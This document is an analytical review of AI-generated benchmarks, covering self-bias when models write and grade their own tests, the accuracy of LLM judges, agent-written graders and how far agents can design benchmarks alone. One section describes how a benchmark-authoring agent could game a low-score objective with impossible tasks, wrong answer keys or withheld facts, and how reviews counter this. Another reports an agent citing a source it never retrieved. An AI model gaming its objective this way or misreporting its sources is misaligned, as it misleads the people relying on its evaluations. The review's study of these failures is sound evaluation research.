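New material can also change what a benchmark measures. Agents scored up to 40% lower on some of the new tasks than on SWE-Bench according to the preprint, and up to 60% lower according to the version published at ICML 2025. The fixes in the new benchmarks are larger and involve more files, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that models had memorised SWE-Bench.

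### The generator's memory as a hidden seed

BenchAgents can start from a task description alone. GPT-4o then proposes topics and phrases problems using patterns it learned in training. These patterns take the place of a seed dataset, but nobody can inspect them as they could a list of test items.

If the same model later takes the test, it may know the chosen topics unusually well, understand the wording more easily and repeat the mistakes in the answer key. The group behind BenchMaker, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this self-bias in two steps:

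relative score = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of a reference group

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-made benchmark

Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it generated, where the group averages 60%. Its relative score is 66/60, or 1.10. If it scores exactly the group average on a human-made test, its relative score there is 1.00, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Dividing by the group average keeps high scores on an easy test from being mistaken for bias.

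Seven models each wrote benchmarks using BenchMaker, then took all the tests. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Scores were measured relative to the average of the same seven models, so the mathematics figure means that models scored, on average, 10.3% above the group average on tests they had written. If the group average were 60%, that would be an advantage of about six percentage points.

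The figures for individual models are less reliable. A model that saw the human-made benchmark in training has an inflated score on it, which can make its self-bias look negative. These distortions cancel out in the average across all seven models.

Yuan and colleagues also tested three possible causes separately:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
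|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The model writes the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model writes the questions, and o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers account for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they probably overlap. Even so, the results suggest that calculating answers with code would remove the largest source of bias.

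Self-bias is less of a concern for BenchAgents' code-based calendar benchmark than for its long-text benchmark, which GPT-4o both wrote and graded.

### Mixing several generators

The remedy in *SILENCER* is to have several models build the benchmark together:

1. The models share their lists of topics and other attributes, and each produces a combined list to guide its questions.
2. They reword one another's questions.
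3. They all answer each question, and its author uses their answers to reconsider the stored one.
4. The system combines the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. It recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

Across three tasks and two generation methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The average correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

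Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the benchmarks. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100, mixing with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. Dilution explains much of this, because a model that wrote a fifth of the questions has an advantage on only that fifth. A model that wrote none of them could still be at a slight disadvantage.

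With o3-mini as the judge, the share of correct labels rose only slightly, from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one label in nine was still wrong. Mixing spreads the benefit of these errors among the models but removes few of them.

### Separating the writer from the grader

In tasks such as translation, a model may both write the test and grade the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied the two roles separately in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated the texts into English. The researchers chose languages with little training data because the models' translations from languages like Chinese all received nearly perfect scores.

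The study compares three arrangements:

- *Writing only*: the model writes the texts, and MetricX-QE, a separate translation metric, scores the translations.
- *Grading only*: the texts come from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and the model scores the translations.
- *Both*: the model writes the texts and scores the translations.

For each text, the three translations are ranked by score. Self-bias is a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative value means that the model favours itself. For example, a model with an average rank of 1.2 on its own benchmark and 1.5 on the others has a self-bias of −0.3.

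| Arrangement | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the models did both the writing and the grading, each one ranked itself first on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound each other, but only Claude's results clearly fit that conclusion. For all three models, the combined bias was significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, however, it was smaller than the bias from grading alone, although this comparison isn't exact because the grading-only test used different texts.

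The method may also exaggerate each model's bias, because it treats the other two models as the standard. If those models also favour themselves, they push their rivals down the ranking.

Although the prompts specified varied topics, lengths and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavily repeated phrases, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Claude also had the smallest bias from writing, which fits the theory that repetitive texts give an advantage to the model that wrote them. But its combined bias from writing and grading was the largest, so grading must matter a great deal too.

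To reduce the bias, the researchers selected the 50 texts from each set of 200 that least resembled the model's other texts. These are the results for Bemba and Aymara:

| Grader | Selection of texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX-QE | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
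| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the difference between the most varied and the most repetitive texts, which is larger than the difference between the most varied texts and randomly selected ones. Random selection is a more useful baseline because it shows what would happen without the filter. Choosing varied texts instead of random ones helped Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude when they graded their own tests. Changing the grader affected Claude much more.

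Xu and colleagues also recommend using languages in which the models are fluent. In a test with chatbot prompts, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.385 in Bemba to −0.018 in English. GPT-4.1's bias barely changed, from −0.218 in Bemba to −0.205 in English, so fluency doesn't reliably remove the bias.

### When self-bias changes the conclusion

Self-bias matters most when one of the models being compared generated the benchmark and the models are close in ability. A six-point advantage can reverse a true gap of two points, but not one of 20. Xu and colleagues also advise particular caution when comparing models of similar ability.

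They found much less bias when the three models ranked weaker open models. All three put Gemma 3 27B ahead of Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B on Bemba, although GPT-4.1 showed some bias towards Qwen. None of the open models had written or graded the tests, so none could gain an advantage from doing so.

Self-bias should also matter less when a developer uses one fixed generator to track a single model over time, though neither study tested this and it is an inference from how the bias works. If self-bias adds three points to a model's score and the true score rises from 60% to 65%, the measured score will rise from 63% to 68%, which is the same five-point improvement.

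This works only if the advantage stays the same, and it may not. Wrong answers are the main source of self-bias in the *SILENCER* experiments, and a better model should repeat fewer of the generator's mistakes. It would then lose marks that the older version gained by repeating them, and the benchmark would understate its progress.

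## Can generated benchmarks grade open-ended answers?

Open-ended tasks have no single stored answer to compare responses with, so a generator has to produce both the prompts and a way to grade the responses.

Existing systems grade open-ended answers in three ways. Code tests the response against each condition in the prompt, a language model grades it against written criteria, or a panel of models grades it and the system combines their marks.

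### Grading with code

The calendar benchmark in BenchAgents is the simplest case, since its code accepts any slot that meets the conditions. EvoEval applies a similar idea to programs. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so Xia and colleagues run each program on a set of inputs and compare its outputs with those of the reference solution. Most of their new problem sets average between 43 and 52 tests per problem, compared with about ten in the original HumanEval.

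This method accepts any program that produces the single expected output for each input. If a problem asked for any route through a maze, a program that found a valid route would still fail if the reference solution had found a different one. The grader would have to check whether the route was valid, as the calendar code does for a slot.

Code can't reliably tell whether an article discusses three remedies for underfitting, so BenchAgents grades its long texts with an LLM judge, GPT-4o.

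### How accurate was the BenchAgents judge?

The judge checks the topic of each text and every type of constraint in its prompt. Butt and colleagues tested these checks on 20 items, using responses also written by GPT-4o. Two people assessed each response, and a constraint counted as met only if both said it was.

| Check | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Topic | 1.00 |
| Positional constraints | 0.90 |
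| Positive constraints | 0.85 |
| Negative constraints | 0.80 |
| Sequencing constraints | 0.80 |
| Conditional constraints | 0.75 |
| Iterative constraints | 0.70 |

Twenty items are too few to establish Butt and colleagues' conclusion that the checks are reliable. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48% to 85%. The lower figures may also be no better than a judge would get by passing every text. Such a judge would score 0.75 on conditional constraints if GPT-4o's texts met them three quarters of the time. Because GPT-4o wrote all the responses, the test doesn't show how well the judge grades the other six models.

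Errors of this size matter most for the strict score, which gives credit only if a response meets every constraint. The article on underfitting described earlier has positive, negative, conditional and iterative constraints. Suppose that the judge is equally accurate whether or not the article meets a constraint, and that its errors are independent, so a mistake on one constraint makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. A flawless article would then pass all four checks with a probability of

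0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.357.

| Constraint types in the prompt | Average share of checks that a flawless text passes | Chance that it passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| The four above | 77.5% | 35.7% |
| All six | 80.0% | 25.7% |

Under these assumptions, even a perfect writer would score more than 40 points lower on the strict measure than on the partial one. Grading errors could therefore explain much of the gap that Butt and colleagues found on the long texts, which they attributed to the difficulty of meeting several constraints at once.

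An article that broke only its iterative constraint would still pass all four checks 15% of the time. The flawless article's strict score would be higher by only about 20 points instead of 100.

The assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. If the judge made most of its mistakes on the same few articles, a flawless text could pass up to 70% of the time. The strict scores would be too high if the judge is too lenient rather than equally wrong in both directions, which it may be, especially since one objection was enough to make the human verdict negative.

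### Newer judges and their criteria

More recent judges do better on some tasks. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a GPT-OSS-20B judge agreed with people on 89.3% of 664 criteria. At that rate, with the same assumptions, a flawless response would pass four checks 64% of the time. These criteria apply to step-by-step reasoning, though, which may be easier to check than an essay.

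Long lists of criteria work better with partial credit. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. A judge with 89.3% accuracy would get 15 independent verdicts all right only 18% of the time, but one wrong verdict changes the weighted total only by that checkpoint's share.

Other studies compare overall marks or preferences:

| Study | Task | Agreement between judge and people |
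|---|---|---|
| *ELBench* (2026) | Teaching and educational writing | 0.83, against 0.856 between people (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
| *RAVEL* (2026) | Writing, editing and expanding texts | Same preference in 88% to 92% of pairs |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) | Making an image to match a target | Correlation of 0.575 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Writing outreach messages | Correlation of 0.171 |
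| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Inventing acronyms | Correlation of 0.156 |

The last two correlations are very low. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* attributes this to the subjectivity of the tasks, since the human raters also agreed with one another less on these than on the images. The judge may therefore not be at fault, but a precise score for inventing acronyms still has no clear meaning if people can't agree on which acronym is better.

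Someone also has to write the grading criteria. BenchAgents largely avoids this problem because its criteria are the constraints in the prompt, but meeting them doesn't make a text good. An article on underfitting could include every required section and still get the subject wrong.

Grading the quality of an answer requires further criteria, and language models aren't yet very good at writing them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written criteria were usually sensible but too generic, and matched human-written ones only moderately well. The results improved when the model was given criteria from similar prompts. This requires a collection of existing criteria, so a generator that needs no seed dataset for its questions might still need one for its grading.

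### A specialised judge for safety

*S-Eval* grades responses only on safety. Its developers, Xiaohan Yuan and colleagues, trained one model to write prompts about 102 risks and another, the critique model, to label each response safe or unsafe, score it and explain the verdict.

The developers collected 100,000 responses from ten models to train the critique model. GPT-4 labelled the responses and explained its labels, and specialists corrected its mistakes. The developers compared the critique model with three other graders on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English responses that people had labelled. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe responses with accuracy on unsafe ones.

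| Grader | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for typical refusal phrases | 74.12% | 70.19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.00% | 72.36% |
| LLaMA Guard 2, a safety classifier | 76.23% | 69.32% |
| *S-Eval* critique model | 92.23% | 88.23% |

Searching for phrases works badly partly because a response can begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. GPT-4 Turbo probably missed many harmful responses. If the published recall figures refer to unsafe responses, as is usual, it caught only 47.6% of them in English, while the critique model caught 84.1%.

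On the same reading, the critique model wrongly flagged about 8% of safe English responses. A model that always responded safely would therefore score about 92%, and a true ten-point difference between two models would appear as about 7.6 points.

These rates may not apply to every model, because all 2,000 test responses came from Qwen-7B-Chat. The critique model is a modified version of the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, so it may be unusually good at judging Qwen responses.

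*S-Eval* also reports that at least three of the four graders agreed on 88.5% of the Chinese responses and 83.7% of the English ones, and takes this as evidence against serious bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least three of four graders choosing randomly between two labels would agree 62.5% of the time.

The critique model also helps choose the test items. The system collects responses to each candidate prompt from several models and discards the prompt if the average safety score is 0.95 or higher. This removes harmless prompts, but it also tends to keep prompts whose safe responses the critique model wrongly marks as unsafe. The critique model's error rate could therefore be higher on the final benchmark than on an ordinary sample.

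### Which marks in the BenchAgents table are right?

*S-Eval* grades free responses without a stored solution, so it works in a generative setting. If the "Yuan et al." row in Butt and colleagues' table refers to *S-Eval*, the cross there is wrong. The cross is easier to defend for Auto-Bench, which stores an answer with each question.

*AutoBencher* is also marked with a cross, but it has two kinds of test. For knowledge and mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a stored answer. This isn't a generative setting, even though the wording of the response can vary. For safety, the system sends harmful requests and counts how often the target model declines. These tests meet the definition because the model can decline in any suitable way, although every correct response is a refusal.

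This grading rule works only if the requests are harmful, since declining a harmless one would be a mistake. Human raters judged that 98.4% of the generated requests carried some risk.

Butt and colleagues may have been judging an earlier version of *AutoBencher*. They cite it under its original subtitle, *Creating Salient, Novel, Difficult Datasets for Language Models*, which doesn't mention safety. Their cross is wrong for the revised paper, though it may have been fair for the earlier one.

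EvoEval's favourable mark is correct, because its tests accept any program that produces the right outputs.

### Letting models grade one another

A single judge may have consistent preferences or blind spots, and a panel can average some of these out. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the models being tested also write the tasks and grade one another. It is separate from the similarly named Auto-Bench and *AutoBencher*.

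Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks one model at random to write a task in one of ten categories, such as logic, history or creative writing.
2. All the models rate the task. If the ratings are too low, the author tries again, and after repeated failures another model takes over.
3. Every model answers the task and then grades every answer, including its own.
4. The system combines the grades and updates each model's influence as a judge.

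If w_r is the weight of judge r and J_rc is the grade it gives to model c, that model's score for the round is

score_c = Σ_r w_r J_rc.

The system keeps a running average of these scores. A model's weight in the next round is its average divided by the sum of all the averages. With three models averaging 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5, the weights would be 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292.

Loi and colleagues say that this weighting gives more influence to reliable judges. But the formula gives more weight to models whose own answers receive higher grades, which measures judging ability only if the best writers are also the best judges. The weights may also differ little, as the example shows, so most of the benefit over a single judge probably comes from simple averaging.

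The evaluation covered 12 open models over 40 rounds and compared the system's ranking with those from two established benchmarks. In the single-judge version, gpt-oss-20b did all the grading.

| Established benchmark | Rank correlation, panel | Rank correlation, single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| GPQA | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The measured correlation is 0.78, but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The advantage on GPQA is too small to mean much. Both benchmarks also have stored answers, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the panel can grade a story.

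An earlier public run is more relevant evidence. Its ranking of 33 models had an 87% correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes for the better of two responses.

A panel can't remove errors that its members share. Loi and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which models reward one another's weaknesses and drift from human standards. Each model also grades its own answers and may favor them, although one vote among 12 has limited influence.

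### Can agents write the graders?

A grading program can often check the result of an AI agent's task, such as fixing code or changing a booking. If an agent could also write the grading program, a benchmark generator could cover many more tasks without a human programmer.

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 existing agents in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. A coding assistant had to write two evaluations for each agent, one from a general request and one from a specific request, making 40 cases. An evaluation counted as a success if it ran the first time and produced meaningful output. Zhou and colleagues also checked how many of the 20 evaluations written from general requests relied at least partly on counting keywords. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

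| Method | Successful evaluations | Evaluations that counted keywords |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, without tools | 17.5% | 60% |
| Coding assistant with the agent's source code | 60.0% | 60% |
| The same, plus records of the agent's actions | 35.0% | 35% |
| The same, with a written plan first | 30.0% | 75% |
| EvalAgent, with instructions, templates and current documentation | 65.0% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues' EvalAgent had only two more successes than the assistant that saw just the source code. However, some of that assistant's evaluations ran on invented test data instead of the agent's real behaviour.

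Planning alone didn't help, because the code often failed to follow the plan. In one case, the plan called for expert ratings from 1 to 5, but the code searched for keywords instead. Another evaluation scored travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a note that a museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

Grades can be wrong even when the run succeeds. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VerifierBench* by having 19 models write grading programs for 222 agent tasks. Each model received the same instructions and environment as an agent attempting the task. The researchers then ran the graders on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models hadn't seen.

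Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). GPT-6 Astra's graders did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. If a benchmark used them, an agent that solved every task, with solutions as varied as the valid ones tested here, would score only about 67%.

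Averaged over the models, the graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to check which functions an agent had called, but 40.2% when the task was to change code and 27.7% when it was to change the state of an environment, such as a customer's account.

In the records of nine models, graders that rejected every solution produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the explicit rejections of valid solutions. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of all graders rejected every solution.

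One grader for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted one for looking up past disputes. Another was meant to count the office items in a shop order but left out the headphones.

The models could test their graders before submitting them, but the tests often shared the graders' mistaken assumptions. For example, if a model wrongly believed that a repair had to be in one file, its sample solutions changed only that file. In other cases, the model submitted the grader even though it had never gotten a correct solution to pass. More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

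A simple precaution is to require every grader to accept at least one known correct solution, as MetaBench-Harness does. This eliminates graders that reject everything, but not those that accept only the expected solution. Yin and colleagues therefore also recommend testing graders on solutions that differ from the expected one in ways the task allows, though they haven't measured how much this helps.

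Grading is easier in BenchAgents because its grading code receives the constraints that produced each item and doesn't have to infer them from the prompt. But graders in established benchmarks also contain mistakes. Yin and colleagues had to exclude 45 of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks because of faults in the original materials. In 35 of these, the grader counted skipped tests as passes, so an agent could get credit for unchecked work.

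## How much of benchmark design can agents do without people?

Besides providing a grader, somebody has to decide what a benchmark should measure, how its items should vary and which checks they must pass. In the BenchAgents paper's table, only BenchAgents has a tick for automating these decisions, but the paper's appendices show that people still made many of them.

### Who designed the BenchAgents benchmarks?

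Butt and colleagues record whether each element of their two benchmarks came from the model, from developers' edits, or from the initial configuration, which includes the task description.

| Part of the design | Model | Developers' edits | Initial configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, parameters | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Calendar, constraints | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Calendar, checks on items | 1 | 1 | 3 |
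| Calendar, grading rules | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Long texts, parameters | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Long texts, example constraints | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Long texts, checks on items | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Long texts, grading rules | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The model proposed most of the calendar parameters, such as the numbers of participants and days. It proposed none for the long texts, where the configuration already specified the writer, role, text type and number of constraints.

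The model contributed most to the grading rules, but these largely follow from the constraints. Once a developer has decided that a meeting must take the first available slot, a check for that is easy to propose. The model also wrote an example of each kind of text constraint, but the six kinds came from the task description.

According to the records, the buffer around meetings came from the configuration, but another appendix describes it as the planning agent's own idea. The difference matters because the buffer is the only constraint that the older Natural Plan benchmark lacks.

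Butt and colleagues measured how much developers edited the agents' work by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the agents' version into the final one, then dividing by the length of the longer version. A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete rewrite.

| Stage | Calendar, plan | Calendar, code | Long texts, plan | Long texts, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
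| Verification | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Evaluation | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The calendar's verification code needed about 3,900 character changes and its evaluation code about 4,400. Butt and colleagues suggest the calendar needed more editing because its code has to handle logical conditions correctly.

These figures are a poor measure of how important the edits were. Renaming a variable can change hundreds of characters, while correcting a reversed inequality sign changes one. People also reviewed all the verification code by hand, and the figures leave out the time they spent reading code that turned out to be fine.

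BenchAgents automated more of the design than the other six systems in the table, but "partly" would be a fairer mark than a tick. Later systems also divide the work between people and agents. BeTaL mainly chooses values for parameters people have listed, and BenchMeUp starts from a specification written by a researcher.

### AutoBenchmark

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much difference human direction makes. The team, from Meta's FAIR laboratory and three universities, built a system called AutoBenchmark (unrelated to AutoBench and Auto-Bench). In it, an AI agent designs benchmarks for autoresearch agents, which are agents that carry out research projects from start to finish. Each run has ten iterations, and each iteration has five steps:

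1. *Proposal*: the author agent defines the skill to measure, compares at least three designs, collects sources and builds ten tasks. Each task includes instructions, evidence, a reference solution and grading criteria.
2. *Reference-solution test*: the system runs the agent's own solution and grades it. If it scores below 0.9 out of 1, the agent has to repair the submission, with at most ten attempts per iteration.
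3. *Solving*: two models attempt each task once, with up to 24 hours per task, and a judge grades their answers.
4. *Review*: five separate judges assess whether the benchmark measures the intended skill, is correct, is feasible, is useful and is good enough overall to publish.
5. *Selection*: the next iteration starts from the version with the lowest score among those that passed all five reviews.

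Muse Spark 1.1 served as the author, the grader, all five reviewers and one of the two solvers. The other solver was the smaller Muse-Glimmer-30B. Two more models were held out, meaning that they took the tests but the author never received their results. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only the final selection. If a benchmark is hard only for the models it was tuned against, the held-out models should do noticeably better on it.

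Li and colleagues compared four levels of human direction:

- *None*: the agent receives only general rules and chooses the subject itself.
- *Coarse*: a person states in one sentence what to test.
- *Detailed*: a person writes a full specification and selects the source material.
- *Detailed, with advice during the run*: a person also looks at the results and tells the agent what to do next.

### The incentive to make tasks impossible

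If a low score were the only goal, the author's best strategy would be to write impossible tasks. Suppose solvers average 60 on a sound task. Removing a file they need may drop the average to zero, and no honest revision can push it lower. A wrong answer key or an unstated requirement would work just as well.

The reference-solution test blocks the simplest version of this strategy, because the author must show that at least one answer passes. But the author writes both the solution and the grading criteria, so a task can still pass the test if both contain the same mistake. The solution can also use a fact that the author has withheld from the solvers.

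The feasibility review is meant to catch such cases. It checks whether a stronger agent could succeed with the evidence supplied, and rejects tasks that are hard because of missing evidence or impossible requirements. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed this review. The agent therefore went back to the third version, and by the eighth iteration it had produced one that scored 43.5 and passed all five reviews.

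From the second iteration on, another judge examines every significant change to the material that solvers can see. It assesses whether an independent author would have made the same change without knowing how the solvers had answered. This makes it harder to tailor a task to the mistakes of particular models.

### What human direction changed

The table gives the held-out models' scores on the selected version of each benchmark. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

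| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Coarse | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | Coarse | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Rebuttal Bench is about whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' concerns. Graveyard Bench is about recognising research ideas that earlier studies have refuted.

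Detailed human direction halved Nemotron's score on Rebuttal Bench, but Opus 5 lost much less. Li and colleagues write that such direction halves the solvers' scores, which doesn't hold for both models. Opus 5 still scored 84.4 on Graveyard Bench with detailed direction, so human input didn't guarantee a hard test for a strong model.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of advice during the run on a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench. Its tasks involve bugs that make model training go wrong without an error message. After five iterations, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. They then split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions: use jobs that take several hours, supply complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the version selected from this branch and 88.1 on the one from the branch without advice.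 Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively.

All three instructions were about how to build the tasks. The subject and source material stayed the same, so the agent apparently had a workable idea but carried it out badly.

### Faults that the scores didn't reveal

The reviewers found several faults that solvers' scores alone would not have identified:

- *Leaked answers*: evidence files that were supposed to be neutral contained notes pointing out what was missing. One note said that a table left out two models "as requested", which told the solver that the authors hadn't fully answered the reviewer.
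- *Memorised bugs*: two programming tasks used textbook mistakes, such as forgetting to clear the gradients between training steps. Muse Spark solved both perfectly, probably because such bugs are widely documented online.
- *A source that the agent never retrieved*: the agent cited a chapter on causal inference, but the file it had saved was the home page of Harvard's school of public health.

The first two faults raise scores, so they look the same as a test that is too easy. The third fault can occur with any score. In the run without human direction, the first version of the benchmark failed all five reviews and the third failed only two. Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, so its scores did not show this improvement.

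### How strong is the evidence?

In the only run without human direction, the agent chose a different subject, so the 32-point difference between 98.0 and 65.9 combines the effects of human direction and the change of subject. Comparing coarse with detailed direction on the same benchmark avoids this problem, but the detailed version also came with selected sources, so it is unclear whether the instructions or the sources made the difference.

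Scores from ten tasks with one attempt each are also imprecise. If results on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two benchmarks has a standard error of about nine points. By that estimate, the 6.3-point drop for Opus 5 on Graveyard Bench could easily be due to chance, while the 17.2-point drop on Rebuttal Bench probably isn't.

Another weakness is that Muse Spark is author, solver and judge, so a mistake it makes in the answer key can also pass its own checks. One published Rebuttal Bench task shows how much depends on the model's judgment. The reviewer wrote that they were satisfied with the reply, but the answer key marks two of the three concerns as partly resolved and the third as unresolved. Solvers are told to ignore the reviewer's satisfaction, which is a defensible rule, but the verdicts are still Muse Spark's, and matching them is worth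 nearly a quarter of the marks.

A published Graveyard Bench task doesn't match the benchmark's description. According to that description, the solver gets a neutral research goal, isn't told which intervention failed, and proposes ten hypotheses. But the task names the intervention, lockable storage for pesticides, and includes both the trial that found no significant benefit and a warning that a plausible mechanism doesn't outweigh a large trial with a null result. It therefore tests whether a model can read a trial report, not whether it avoids dead ends when it proposes ideas. If the task comes from a version that passed review, the judge that checks whether tasks test the intended skill missed the mismatch.

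### Does BenchHarness contradict these results?

Xiong, Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about automation in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026). Their system, BenchHarness (previously called Benchmark Agent), starts from a short request, such as to test whether a model can follow one speaker when several talk at once. A planner divides the request into subtasks, searches for annotated datasets that could support them and decides how many items to take from each. A second component designs and writes the items, reviews them and repairs a faulty draft once. The system can then analyze a model's mistakes to guide another round of writing.

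Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks with a system run by GPT-6.1-Sol. Each has 200 items, and the benchmarks use text, images and sound. For one item, the system started with a photograph of a German Shepherd, looked up the breed's traditional work guarding the edges of grazing land, and wrote a question about reassigning the dog's herding duties.

Human reviewers checked all 3,200 items and judged 98.2% of the answers correct, but they had help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that wrote the items. Two reviewers also judged whether 50 items from each benchmark tested the intended skill, and 99.6% passed.

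The structure of the system seems to help. Xiong and colleagues compared it with a single agent given the same request and tools, using four models on three of the benchmarks. The average score for testing the intended skill was 78.2 out of 100 with the single agent and 92.1 with the full system, although the scores came from two LLM judges, one of which was again GPT-6.1-Sol.

These results sound much better than AutoBenchmark's, but they mostly concern whether the items are correct and relevant. On difficulty, the two studies are closer. These are some of the scores on the seven benchmarks that combine images and text:

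| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (the author) | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 19.0% | 54.0% |

The benchmarks separate weaker models well but are nearly saturated for the strongest. The benchmark from AutoBenchmark's unaided run was also nearly saturated, as Opus 5 scored 98.0 and the model that wrote the benchmark scored 90. The benchmarks with sound were harder, but Xiong and colleagues tested only five models on them, none from the GPT or Gemini families.

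When scores are near the maximum, errors in the answer key also start to matter. On the geography benchmark, reviewers accepted 193 of the key's 200 answers, but GPT-6.1-Sol got credit for 197, so it must have matched at least four answers the reviewers had rejected. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same score, so either the two models share some mistakes or the reviewers rejected some correct answers.

BenchHarness also relies on human work beyond the short requests it takes. People had already collected and labelled the data in its source pool, General-Bench, which includes some existing benchmarks. In AutoBenchmark's terms, the human direction BenchHarness receives is between coarse and detailed. BenchHarness also writes single questions, whereas AutoBenchmark has to build research environments in which an agent may work for a day.

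The two studies are therefore largely compatible. Current agents can turn a request and good source material into mostly correct questions, but neither study shows an agent producing, without human help, a benchmark that is both sound and hard for the best models.

### Scoring models as benchmark designers

In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues measured benchmark design as a skill in its own right. They summarised existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts as "domain cards", which list topics, typical terms and requirements such as the language. Six models wrote items from these cards, and ten models answered the items.

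In the table below, discrimination is the average correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the other items. Higher values mean the items separate strong models from weak ones more reliably.

| Designer | Items removed as faulty | Discrimination | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84.0% |
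| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 80.8% |

All six designers wrote fairly easy tests, in line with the AutoBenchmark result. Their ranking depends on the subject. Qwen3-Next had the lowest discrimination overall but the highest, 0.434, on computer science in Chinese.

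Zheng and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well models design tests and how well they answer them, and conclude that the two are distinct skills. But at most eight models served in both roles, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.85.

BenchBench covers only part of the design process. The researchers fixed the topics, question formats and mix of difficulty levels in advance, so the models did not choose what was worth measuring.

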